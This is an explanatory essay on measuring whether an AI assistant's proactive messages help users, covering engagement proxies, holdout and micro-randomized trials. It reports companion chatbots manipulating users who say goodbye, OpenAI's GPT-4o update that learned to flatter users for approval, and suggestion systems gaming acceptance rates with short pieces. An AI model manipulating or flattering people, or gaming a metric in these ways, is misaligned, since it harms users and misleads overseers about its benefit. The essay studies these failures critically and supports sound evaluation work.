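Choosing suggestions by their chance of acceptance can also make them worse. A programmer is more likely to accept one correct line than seven lines that all have to be correct, so a system can win more acceptances by offering a good answer in small pieces. Mozannar and colleagues tested this by cutting off correct solutions to 164 programming problems at different points and using a model that predicts acceptance to rank the pieces. When the programmer had already written at least a line of the solution, the top-ranked piece ended within the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was only the first token, which is a word or part of a word. The model may have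 learned to favor short pieces partly because Copilot tends to show short suggestions.

GitHub describes a similar problem with Copilot in *The road to better completions*. The company originally optimized for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code, which is closer to what developers want. Other targets can go wrong too. When GitHub trained a newer model by rewarding good suggestions, an early version wrote suggestions that were too long and full of unnecessary comments.

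An assistant that sends messages could take similar shortcuts. If its maker rewards it for replies, it may learn that "Did you sleep well?" gets more replies than a warning about an unusual bank charge, which the user might deal with by calling the bank instead of replying.

### Getting replies through curiosity, politeness and anger

People also reply to messages that don't help them. The best evidence comes from companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a study led from Harvard Business School, examines what these chatbots write when users say goodbye. These messages respond to something the user just wrote, so they aren't strictly proactive. But they reach people who want to stop, which makes them a good test of whether a message can get replies without offering help.

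The researchers first audited six popular apps, with 200 goodbyes for each. A language model played the user and sent a goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers classed an answer as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, or ignored the goodbye. The rates were 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai, an average of 37.4 percent. Flourish, a wellness app, gave no manipulative answers, so a companion app doesn't have to work this way. Because the goodbyes were artificial and came early, the audit doesn't show how often people who have used an app for months get such answers.

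In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. Each randomly received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones modeled on those in the audit. They could then leave or continue chatting for up to ten minutes.

After the neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. People who instead got the most effective alternative, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four alternatives, one of which described the chatbot grabbing the user by the arm, also raised the average, to between 0.9 and 1.6 messages.

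De Freitas and colleagues then read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative farewell. About 75 percent repeated that they were leaving, 43 percent answered politely, 31 percent continued out of curiosity and 15 percent objected (a conversation could fit several categories). A dashboard that counts replies as successes would include all of these people, even though most were still trying to leave.

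Participants also rated how they had felt just after the chatbot's farewell. Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. These links are less certain than the effect on replies, because the researchers randomized the farewells and not the feelings. Guilt may matter more with a companion someone has known for months, which this experiment couldn't test.

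A second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the finding on enjoyment. It compared the "one more thing" message with a neutral farewell after 5 or 15 minutes of chat. On a 100-point scale, the message raised curiosity from about 51 to 68, but people rated how enjoyable it would be to continue at about 57 with either farewell. The message was as effective at getting replies after 5 minutes as after 15.

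The last experiment suggests that only some manipulative messages would drive users away, so retention would reveal only part of the problem. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and predicted how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 for a neutral farewell, 74 for the arm-grabbing message and 70 for one in which the chatbot begged the user to stay. The message that won the most replies, "one more thing", averaged 43, which is not significantly different from the neutral farewell, although readers did find it more manipulative. A later summary, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), adds that people reply less out of curiosity when they perceive an intent to manipulate.

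A message like "I noticed something about your spending. Want to know what?" from an email or shopping assistant makes people curious enough to reply. Stating the finding in the message would probably get fewer replies and save people a step. A deployer can check for this effect by reading a sample of replies. If it is happening, many replies will be short and polite, repeat that the person is busy, or ask what the message was about, and few will lead to a finished task.

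### Reporting replies before the novelty wears off

As with Muse's daily users, newcomers can keep an average high for a while. Suppose people answer 40 percent of messages in their first month and 10 percent afterwards. A service with equal numbers of new and older users has a reply rate of 25 percent, and it can stay there as long as enough newcomers arrive. Once they stop arriving, the rate drops to 10 percent, even though the messages haven't changed. The deployer can see this decline earlier by following the same people from their first message onward, because the average over all users can hide it.

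The Twitter study has some evidence that people learn to ignore messages. After ignoring several notifications in a row, users opened a smaller share than they usually did, and after opening several in a row they opened a larger share. But this is only a correlation. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who ignores notifications on weekdays and opens them on weekends would produce the same pattern without learning anything.

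Short tests can therefore make frequent messages look better than they are. A secondhand copy of a 2023 *Analytics at Meta* post describes an experiment in which some Facebook users got only a few notifications. They used Facebook less at first, but their use slowly recovered, and after a year it was higher than that of people who got the usual number. I would not put much weight on a reposted account of one experiment, but it fits the idea that frequent interruptions can increase visits now but reduce them later.

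### Solving the problem

Helpful messages can also reduce use, as a break reminder does when it works. If an assistant answers a question fully the first time, the user asks no follow-up questions. People who keep returning may do so because the assistant hasn't solved their problem.

Bad service can raise usage counts. Kohavi (2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave some users very poor results. The number of different searches per user rose by more than 10 percent, and revenue rose too. Presumably people searched again because they hadn't found what they wanted. Microsoft judged Bing's progress by its share of searches and its revenue, so the bug looked like an improvement by those measures.

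Repeated questions about the same thing are a sign that a user's problem is unsolved. When use falls, a deployer has to find out whether people are satisfied or have given up. For example, one person may set up automatic payments after a bill reminder and never respond to another, while a second may find the reminders annoying and mute them. Their activity in the app looks almost the same, but only the second person is likely to keep paying late fees.

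## Choosing a measure of benefit and testing whether engagement can stand in for it

Satisfied and annoyed users can behave alike in the app, so a deployer needs to measure benefit as well as use. It should choose its measure of benefit before it sends any messages, because a team that looks at ten measures afterwards will usually find one that went up.

### Six ways to measure benefit

An assistant that requests refunds or books classes already logs the tasks it completes, so counting them takes almost no extra work. A finished booking is also closer to what users want than a reply is. But tasks differ in size and value. *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) makes this point about software teams, whose features and bug fixes vary so much that counting them doesn't show which team is faster.

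Programming has some of the best data on how far such counts can differ from the output of finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub as they adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that take a task and work alone.

| What developers produced | Amount with all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
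|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for people to use) | 1.3 times |

Lines of code per release rose about thirteenfold. The researchers attribute this to people still having to review code and launch products, which limits how much writing code faster can help. They also found that the number of new apps had grown in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

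The study wasn't randomized. Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, but someone who takes up a new tool may also be starting a big project, which could inflate every row of the table. This is less likely to explain the steep drop from the first row to the last, because both rows measure the same developers.

Time saved is a more general measure, and a deployer can subtract the time that messages take up, but people judge time saved badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, 16 experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) of 2 to 39 percent (METR, 2026). Yet the programmers believed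 that AI had shortened the tasks by 20 percent (Dubach, 2026).

AI tools have improved greatly since then, and the slowdown has probably become a speedup. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

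Programmers who used AI agents also found it hard to report how long a task took, because they often did other work while they waited. Anyone who deploys an assistant that works in the background will have the same difficulty measuring task time.

A study can avoid refusals by giving everyone the same task and some kind of help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training an AI model. Those randomly assigned the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A deployer could similarly give two groups the same list of errands and let the assistant speak first in only one group. Because the errands would be staged, this wouldn't show how often people need a prompt in ordinary life.

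Most of the tools in these programming studies were not proactive, since the agents mostly wait for instructions. Autocomplete does make unrequested suggestions, and by itself it raised lines of code by 228 percent and releases by 10 percent. The studies are therefore good evidence about how measures can differ, but weak evidence about outreach.

Records of school grades, pharmacy refills and bank payments are often the best measure of whether a reminder helped, because they cover people who never reply and exist in the same form for the holdout group. The deployer also can't raise the numbers by changing a button. But the records can take months to arrive, the deployer needs permission to see them, and they don't show whether the reminder annoyed people. Some are themselves proxies, since a person can collect a refill and not take the pills.

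Only users can report annoyance, so some ratings are necessary. A rating a week after the message is better than one straight after it, because by then the person knows whether the refund came. It is still an opinion, though, and can shift with what the person has heard. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the programmers who had misjudged their speed.

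Willingness to pay covers time, annoyance and everything else the user cares about. A deployer can ask users how much money they would want to go a month without the messages, then carry out the deal with a few of them so that users have a reason to answer honestly. The programmers who turned down $50 an hour because they would have had to work without AI evidently valued it highly. But people pay for what they believe a product does, and the programmers in the 2025 trial might well have paid for tools that slowed them down. They might also have been right to, if the tools made the work more pleasant. The amounts also depend on income, because $5 means less to a rich user than to a poor one.

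The last measure is how many people switch the feature on when it is off by default. Doing so takes a little effort, so it suggests that they expect to benefit. The adoption rate depends heavily on the default. If 5 percent of users would switch a feature on and 5 percent would switch it off, its adoption rate is 5 percent when it is off by default and 95 percent when it is on by default, though most users have expressed no view in either case. People also switch the feature on before they have seen any of its messages, so a deployer could let it lapse after a month and count how many people renew it.

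For most messages, the best main measure is the outcome the message is meant to improve, recorded the same way for everyone in both groups. A bill reminder, for example, should reduce late fees. A morning briefing has no such obvious outcome, so evaluators may have to rely on renewals and measured time. They can also ask users later whether the message annoyed them.

### The case for engagement

Engagement data takes less time and money to collect than most of these measures, which matters most for small, frequent decisions. A team that wants to compare fifty wordings of a reminder can't wait a school year for each result. It may also need only a few thousand users to detect a difference in replies between two wordings, but would need far more to detect a small change in grades.

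People also tend to return to what helps them and drop what doesn't. OpenAI applies this argument to subscriptions, reasoning that people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more and will subscribe for the long term. A company can pay to attract users to a useless product for the first month, but it will struggle to keep them for two years.

The argument depends on two links. Early use has to predict later use, and later use has to reflect benefit.

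Evidence for the first link is strong. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most agreed that a change that raises use in a short experiment rarely lowers it in the long run, although the size of the effect often shifts. At Pinterest, for instance, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7 percent at first, but the effect later shrank to 2.5 percent.

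Zhang, Zhao and colleagues checked this on 200 randomized tests at Netflix (*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, 2023). Conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from 63 days about 95 percent of the time. But many tests find no clear effect, and agreement on those is easy. Among changes that were clearly good after 63 days, the 14-day data identified only 65 to 79 percent. Agreement can be high even when many good changes are missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are good, and a team using the early data approves 70 of them and 20 others by mistake. With 30 good changes missed, the team makes 50 errors in total, which is still 95 percent agreement.

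The exceptions often involve quality. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar posts for a random group of users. Their activity was higher after a month by most measures, but lower after two years. Another exception, much closer to outreach, is Facebook's experiment with fewer notifications, in which use fell and then recovered.

### Use that people would not endorse

The second link is harder to defend. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host. A guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl somewhere else. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted a refill.

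Their model gives each person a deliberate self and an impulsive self. The person sees a series of items, such as posts or videos, and four numbers describe what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the deliberate self still wants more
- *W* is the value of what the person could do with that time instead
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self wants another
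- *p* is the chance that an item triggers an impulse to take the next one automatically.

The deliberate self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Impulse then adds *p*/(1 − *p*) more, which are worth nothing to the deliberate self and cost *W* each. Kleinberg and colleagues count benefit from the deliberate self's point of view, so the averages are:

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

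The table applies these formulas to a made-up product and three ways of changing it, with *W* equal to 1.

| Version | *v* | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| More drawn out | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

All three changes lengthen the session from two items to five, so a company that sees only session length can't tell them apart. One of them more than doubles the benefit, and the other two reduce it. The last row, which involves no impulse, resembles a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do, or an assistant that spreads one piece of news over five messages.

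The model also explains why heavy users sometimes quit abruptly. In the third version, sessions get longer as *p* rises until, at *p* = 0.8, they average six items and the benefit is zero. Beyond that point the deliberate self foresees the wasted time and stays away altogether, so usage is highest just before the person quits.

Use tracks benefit when impulse rarely drives the next item and all the items a company could offer have roughly equal value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a limit on how much users can lose under these conditions if the company maximizes session length instead of benefit. For example, suppose that *p*, the chance that impulse drives the next item, is at most 0.1, and that the average value per item in every version is within 0.1 of 3. If the best version for users has five items per session and a benefit of 10, users lose at most about 1.3 of that benefit when the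 company maximizes session length.

In this model, people who start every session themselves can stay away from a product that would leave them worse off on average. Proactive messages weaken that protection. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that content that reaches people on other sites gives the deliberate self no chance to refuse at the start, and a notification can work similarly. With *p* at 0.9 in the third version, nobody would choose to open the app. If a message led a user to open it on impulse, the session would produce 11 items of activity and leave the user worse off by 5.

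The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate *p* for any real product. A chatbot that answers a goodbye with "one more thing" is closer to chips. An assistant that runs errands is probably closer to salad, since few people feel an urge to keep requesting things like refunds.

Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest ways to find out whether users want the engagement. A company can ask people how long they wanted to spend and compare that with how long they actually spent. It can check whether fewer people visit while those who visit stay longer. And if more users choose to add breaks as the company increases engagement, the extra engagement is probably unwelcome. For an assistant, the equivalent would be more people setting quiet hours or limiting its messages.

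### What went wrong at Bing and OpenAI

The Bing bug that made search results worse raised revenue per user by more than 30 percent. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, explain that people clicked more on ads, because the ads now looked better than the results. To find a safer measure than searches or revenue, they split the number of searches in a month into three parts:

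searches = users × sessions per user × searches per session

A randomized experiment fixes the number of users in each group. Searches per session should usually fall when results improve, provided people are finding what they want rather than giving up. That leaves sessions per user, which Microsoft chose as a key measure, assuming that satisfied users come back more often. A later experiment, described by Sigerson and colleagues, supports this choice. Bing deliberately worsened its results for some users, who at first put more effort into each task but gradually came back less often.

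The maker of an assistant that sends messages would have to count only the sessions that users start unprompted. Even that number can fall when a morning briefing answers a question that a user would otherwise have opened the app to ask.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a randomized test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests before launch measured flattery. OpenAI launched the update based on the users'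 reactions, finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The check was also flawed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then tested it partly by whether users approved. A model that had learned to please people would do well on that test whether or not it helped them. The testers' unease was more informative because nobody had trained the model to satisfy them. OpenAI has since committed to block launches on the basis of such judgments, even when the numbers look good.

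An assistant that learns from replies could fail in the same way, and a test that counts replies wouldn't detect the failure. The deployer needs at least one measure that it never uses for training.

### Testing a proxy on past experiments

A deployer can test its proxy by reviewing past experiments in which it recorded both the proxy and the outcome, and checking whether changes that moved the proxy also moved the outcome. A correlation between people, such as higher grades among students who reply more, doesn't show this.

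In this invented example, a deployer has tested six changes to a bill reminder. Each test randomly assigned half of the users to the old version and half to the new one.

| Change to the reminder | Effect on replies | Effect on bills paid on time |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording | +4% | +0.6 points |
| Sent two days earlier | +6% | +1.1 points |
| Includes a "pay now" button | +9% | +1.5 points |
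| Sent twice | +15% | 0 |
| Hides the amount until the user replies | +12% | −0.3 points |
| Offers automatic payment | −20% | +2.4 points |

In the first three tests, replies were a good proxy for benefit, with each extra 6 percent in replies accompanied by about one more percentage point of bills paid on time. A team that had run only those tests would expect sending the reminder twice to add 2.5 points, but it adds nothing. If the team chose by replies alone, it would adopt the double reminder and reject automatic payment, which helps users most.

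The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted generally agreed that a proxy works only for experiments of the same kind. One described how a company might find that people active on day 7 are usually still active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications raise activity on day 7, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did in the old data.

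Chance can also make a bad proxy look good. If one group happens to contain more organized people, it will have more replies and more bills paid on time, even when the two versions are identical. Across a hundred small experiments with no real effects, the two measures would then seem to move together. To avoid this, a deployer can randomly split each experiment's users in half and measure the effect on replies in one half and on payments in the other. Chance differences in one half are independent of those in the other, so any remaining link is much more likely to be real.

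The tests from Netflix, Microsoft and the other platforms all used later engagement or revenue as the outcome, so they don't show that engagement predicts user benefit. A deployer that wants to know whether it does has to measure benefit in some of its own experiments.

### Predicting the outcome from early measures

Sometimes a deployer has early measures from an experiment but can't wait for the outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measures into one prediction:

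1. Take other data that include both the early measures and the final outcome, and estimate how the measures predict the outcome.
2. Use that formula to predict the outcome for each person in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the group without the treatment from the average in the group with it.

If the formula is a simple weighted sum, this means multiplying the effect on each early measure by its weight and adding the results. Suppose that in old data each extra session a week goes with a 3-point increase in the percentage of bills paid on time. If reminders add half a session a week, the predicted benefit is 1.5 points.

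The prediction is correct only if the messages affect on-time payment entirely through the early measures. Among people with the same early measures and background, knowing who got the messages shouldn't help predict who pays on time. Outreach can easily violate this condition. For example, someone who reads an alert on a locked screen and pays by phone benefits without starting a session. Replies can't be used as an early measure in a comparison with a holdout group, because people who get no messages have nothing to reply to. The link between early measures and outcome must also be the same in the old data as in the new experiment, which is doubtful if users used to start sessions on their own and now start them in response to notifications.

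Athey and colleagues tested the method on a 1980s program that helped welfare recipients in Riverside, California, find work. Over nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set that result aside and tried to predict it from Riverside's early results, using a formula based on data from three other places in California.

| Early data used | Predicted effect | Standard error |
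|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1.1 points | 0.3 |
| First four quarters | 4.7 points | 0.5 |
| First six quarters | 6.1 points | 0.6 |

The prediction from six quarters of data was close to the true effect of 6.4 points. Assuming instead that the average effect in those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, almost double the true effect, because the program's effect faded. The first-quarter prediction had the smallest standard error but was the furthest from 6.4. A standard error covers only chance, so a prediction from the wrong early measures can have a small standard error and still be far off.

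The method has also worked in business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers chose whom to target by predicted revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, their estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Targeting by short-term revenue alone was not detectably better than the company's existing practice.

The old data can mislead even when the treatment works entirely through the early measures. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unrecorded factor may affect both the early measure and the outcome. In the bill example, organized people may open the app more and pay on time, so the 3 points per session may come mostly from being organized. An extra half session would then add far less than 1.5 points. Such predictions tend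 to be too high, and a product can raise engagement while long-term retention falls.

Learning the formula from past randomized experiments avoids much of this problem, because the groups in each experiment contain about the same share of organized people. But few deployers have run enough experiments for long enough. A formula with five early measures needs at least five experiments, and usually many more to be estimated precisely. Sigerson and colleagues note that checking an existing proxy takes far fewer experiments, so a small deployer could start with one simple proxy and one or two experiments that run until the real outcome can be measured.

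## Comparing people who were contacted with people who were not

Once a deployer has chosen a measure of benefit, it can test its messages with a randomized trial in five steps. The deployer has to complete the first three before any results come in, so that nobody can later pick a group or date that makes the messages look more helpful.

1. Keep a random holdout group. A computer should draw it from everyone who would otherwise get messages, before the first message goes out.
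2. Choose whether to randomize people, teams or moments. Randomizing people is the usual choice and suits questions about lasting benefit. If a message to one person reaches others, as when an assistant posts in a shared Slack channel, it is better to randomize whole teams. Randomizing moments means that the same person gets a message on some occasions and not on others, which shows what a message does in the short run.
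3. Fix the main outcome and its date. The trial-reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks researchers to specify what they measure, how they express each person's result, how they combine the results in a group, and when they measure. For a bank's assistant, "more saving" is too vague. "The share of customers with at least $200 in savings on March 31" is specific enough. The bank should also list likely harms, such as overdraft fees for customers who move too much into savings.
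4. Measure the outcome the same way in both groups, without relying on replies. Bank records meet this condition. A question in the chat doesn't, because customers who like the assistant are more likely to answer it. Some outcomes leave no record. In the texting study *Personalizing digital mental health*, for example, participants rated their mood in reply to a text, so the researchers learned nothing about the mood of people who didn't answer.
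5. Analyze everyone as assigned. A customer who muted the assistant on the first day still belongs to the outreach group. Medical researchers often break this rule. According to Dodd, White and Williamson (2017), in *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, analyses that researchers describe as intention-to-treat often leave out patients who didn't follow their treatment.

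### A worked example

In this invented trial, a bank splits 100,000 customers into two equal groups. Its assistant contacts one group to encourage them to have $200 in savings by March 31, and 20 percent of that group reply.

| | Contacted | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Reached the goal | 15,200 (30.4%) | 15,000 (30.0%) |
| Reached it, among repliers | 4,500 of 10,000 (45%) | Unknown |
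| Reached it, among non-repliers | 10,700 of 40,000 (26.75%) | Unknown |

The intention-to-treat effect is 0.4 percentage points, or 200 additional customers who reached the goal. The responder comparison, between customers who replied and those who did not, gives a difference of just over 18 points. The repliers were probably better savers to begin with, like the conscientious students who answer study reminders, yet the bank could truthfully advertise that customers who talk to its assistant are 68 percent more likely to reach their goal.

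The same problem arose in the Coronary Drug Project, a trial that began in the 1960s and gave a placebo to some men who had survived a heart attack. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, describe the original finding that men who took their placebo reliably had a five-year survival rate 10.9 percentage points higher than men who didn't. The placebo can hardly have caused this gap, so the reliable men must have differed in other ways, such as being healthier. A study cited in *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* linked reliable placebo-taking to fewer road and workplace accidents.

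A responder comparison could therefore have made clofibrate, one of the real drugs, appear to save lives. But Dodd and colleagues report that 20.0 percent of all the men assigned to clofibrate died within five years, compared with 20.9 percent of those assigned to the placebo.

Statistical adjustment can sometimes remove this kind of gap. Murray and Hernán adjusted for 39 characteristics recorded at the start and for changes in the men's health at later visits, and their main estimate of the gap fell to almost exactly zero. They argue that adjustment can work with data this rich. However, the 95 percent interval ran from about −12 to 13 points, and they knew the right answer was zero only because the pills were inert. A bank studying its assistant can adjust for when each customer last opened the app, but it may have no record that a customer is about to lose a job.

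### How many people a trial needs

Even the 0.4-point difference may be due to chance. Its standard error is

√(0.304 × 0.696 / 50,000 + 0.300 × 0.700 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0029,

or 0.29 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about −0.2 to 1.0. The messages might have done slight harm, nothing at all, or more than twice as much good as the estimate suggests.

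Before starting, the bank should have worked out how many customers it needed. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they expect. The number of people needed in each group is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.304 × 0.696 + 0.300 × 0.700) / 0.004² ≈ 206,600.

With only 50,000 people per group, the power is about 28 percent, so the bank would probably miss a real benefit of this size. Detecting a benefit half as large takes about four times as many people, because the effect is squared in the sample-size formula.

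Randomizing teams instead of individuals requires even more people, because teammates tend to have similar outcomes. If *m* is the team size and *r* is the correlation between teammates' outcomes, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many people. For teams of 10 and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1.45 times as many, or about 300,000 people per group.

The groups don't have to be the same size. A bank with about 2.2 million customers could detect the same effect by withholding messages from 5 percent of them, or 108,000. That is about half as many people as would go without messages in an even split, but the trial includes five times as many people in total.

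*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a holdout that Facebook used on the day of the 2012 US presidential election. Facebook showed most adult American users a reminder to vote and posts about friends who had voted, but showed neither to one percent of users. The researchers then matched about 15 million users to public voting records, which show whether a person voted even if they clicked on nothing.

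Turnout was 74.08 percent among those assigned both kinds of message and 73.91 percent in the holdout. The difference was 0.17 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of −0.05 to 0.40. The interval was this wide because the holdout had only about 150,000 people, although the outreach group had almost 14.5 million. Splitting 600,000 people evenly between the two groups would have been about as precise.

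Adjusting for past behavior can make an estimate more precise, because it accounts for some of the differences between people. When Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 points, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.44. This adjustment is safe because a message sent in 2012 couldn't affect a vote in 2010.

### The effect on people who reply

The bank may also want to know how much the messages helped the customers who replied. The holdout must also contain customers who would have replied if messaged, but nobody knows which ones they are. *Practical inference for a complier average causal effect in cluster randomised trials* (Edwards, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate those customers' results as a group.

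Because the bank assigned customers at random, about 10,000 people in the holdout would have replied to a message and 40,000 would have ignored it. If a message does nothing for people who ignore it, those 40,000 reach the goal at the same rate as the contacted non-repliers, 26.75 percent. They then account for 10,700 of the holdout's 15,000 successes, and the would-be repliers account for the other 4,300, a rate of 43 percent. Contacted customers who replied reached the goal 45 percent of the time, so the messages raised their rate by 2 points. The other 16 points of the gap between repliers and non-repliers would have existed without the messages.

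Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share who replied gives the same answer: 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. It also makes the 95 percent interval five times as wide, from about −1 to 5 points, so this calculation can't make up for a trial that was too small.

The assumption that messages have no effect on non-repliers is often doubtful for outreach, because people can act on a message without answering it. If the messages raised success among non-repliers by half a percentage point, that would account for all 200 additional successes, and the repliers would have gained nothing. Messages can also harm non-repliers, for instance by annoying them into muting the bank's app. If success among non-repliers fell by a quarter of a point, the gain among repliers would be 3 points instead of 2.

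The assumption is safer when people can benefit only by doing something the researchers can see. In *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence*, Hesser (2020) reanalyzed a trial of online therapy for irritable bowel syndrome in which only 55 percent of the treatment group reached the part being tested. The average improvement was 0.42 standard deviations for everyone assigned to treatment and an estimated 0.76 for those who reached that part. People who never reached it couldn't learn anything from it, but Hesser notes that they may still feel demoralized by having missed an opportunity.

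The intention-to-treat effect is more useful for deciding whether to message everyone, because it includes the people who will ignore the messages. The effect on repliers is more useful for deciding whether getting more people to reply is worth the effort, although people newly persuaded to reply may benefit less than those who already do.

### Randomizing moments

A micro-randomized trial repeatedly randomizes whether each person gets a message. Researchers developed the method for health apps such as HeartSteps, which encourages inactive people to walk. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* gives the example of a daily reminder to take medication, which a four-month trial could randomize more than 100 times per person.

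1. Choose the decision points, the times when a message might help. Here there is one each morning.
2. Check whether a message would be appropriate. HeartSteps sent no suggestions while people were driving, and a medication trial could skip mornings when the patient has already taken the pill.
3. At every remaining decision point, let a computer decide at random whether to send the reminder. The chance need not be 50 percent. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, recommend considering how much of a burden each option is, so researchers might send a disruptive message less often.
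4. Measure a short-term outcome, whether or not a reminder went out. An electronic pill bottle could record whether the patient opened it within an hour.
5. Compare the average outcome after a reminder with the average after none. If the chance of a reminder varied, the analysis has to weight the moments accordingly.
6. Check whether the effect depends on circumstances, such as the day of the week or how many reminders the patient has had lately.

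With 200 patients and 100 mornings, the trial has up to 20,000 random decisions. Every patient appears on both sides of the comparison, so lasting differences between organized and forgetful patients affect the result much less. A small study can therefore detect effects that would take far more people to detect if each person were randomized only once. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015) proposes the design as a first experimental step in developing an app, with enough participants to detect near-term effects.

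Meta's random dropping of half its daily Instagram notifications follows the same logic.

The result is the effect in the next hour or day, which can make a reminder look very effective when it only makes patients take their pill sooner. Suppose patients open the bottle within an hour on 60 percent of mornings with a reminder and 40 percent of mornings without one. Measuring at midnight instead might show that they take the pill on 85 percent of days either way.

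Fatigue is harder to detect. Suppose patients who never get reminders take their pill on 80 percent of days. Other patients, after weeks of reminders, are tired of them and no longer keep track themselves, so they take the pill on 75 percent of days with a reminder and 70 percent without one. A micro-randomized trial would correctly show that a reminder raises the rate that day by 5 percentage points, but patients would have done better without the program. Only a holdout group that never gets reminders would reveal that harm.

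The usual analysis doesn't cover lasting effects. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, points out that researchers assume such effects exist based on theories of behavior. The paper offers a way to estimate how a message at each decision point changes an outcome at the end of the trial. In HeartSteps, earlier suggestions had a larger lasting effect than later ones.

A trial can also randomize both people and moments. *Improving Affective Associations With Physical Activity via a Message-Based mHealth Intervention (WalkToJoy)*, a six-week walking study, randomly assigned each person to one of eight combinations of message features. It also randomized when some of the messages went out, to learn how those messages affected step counts over the next four hours. A deployer could similarly keep a permanent holdout and randomize moments for everyone else.

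### Varying the number and content of messages

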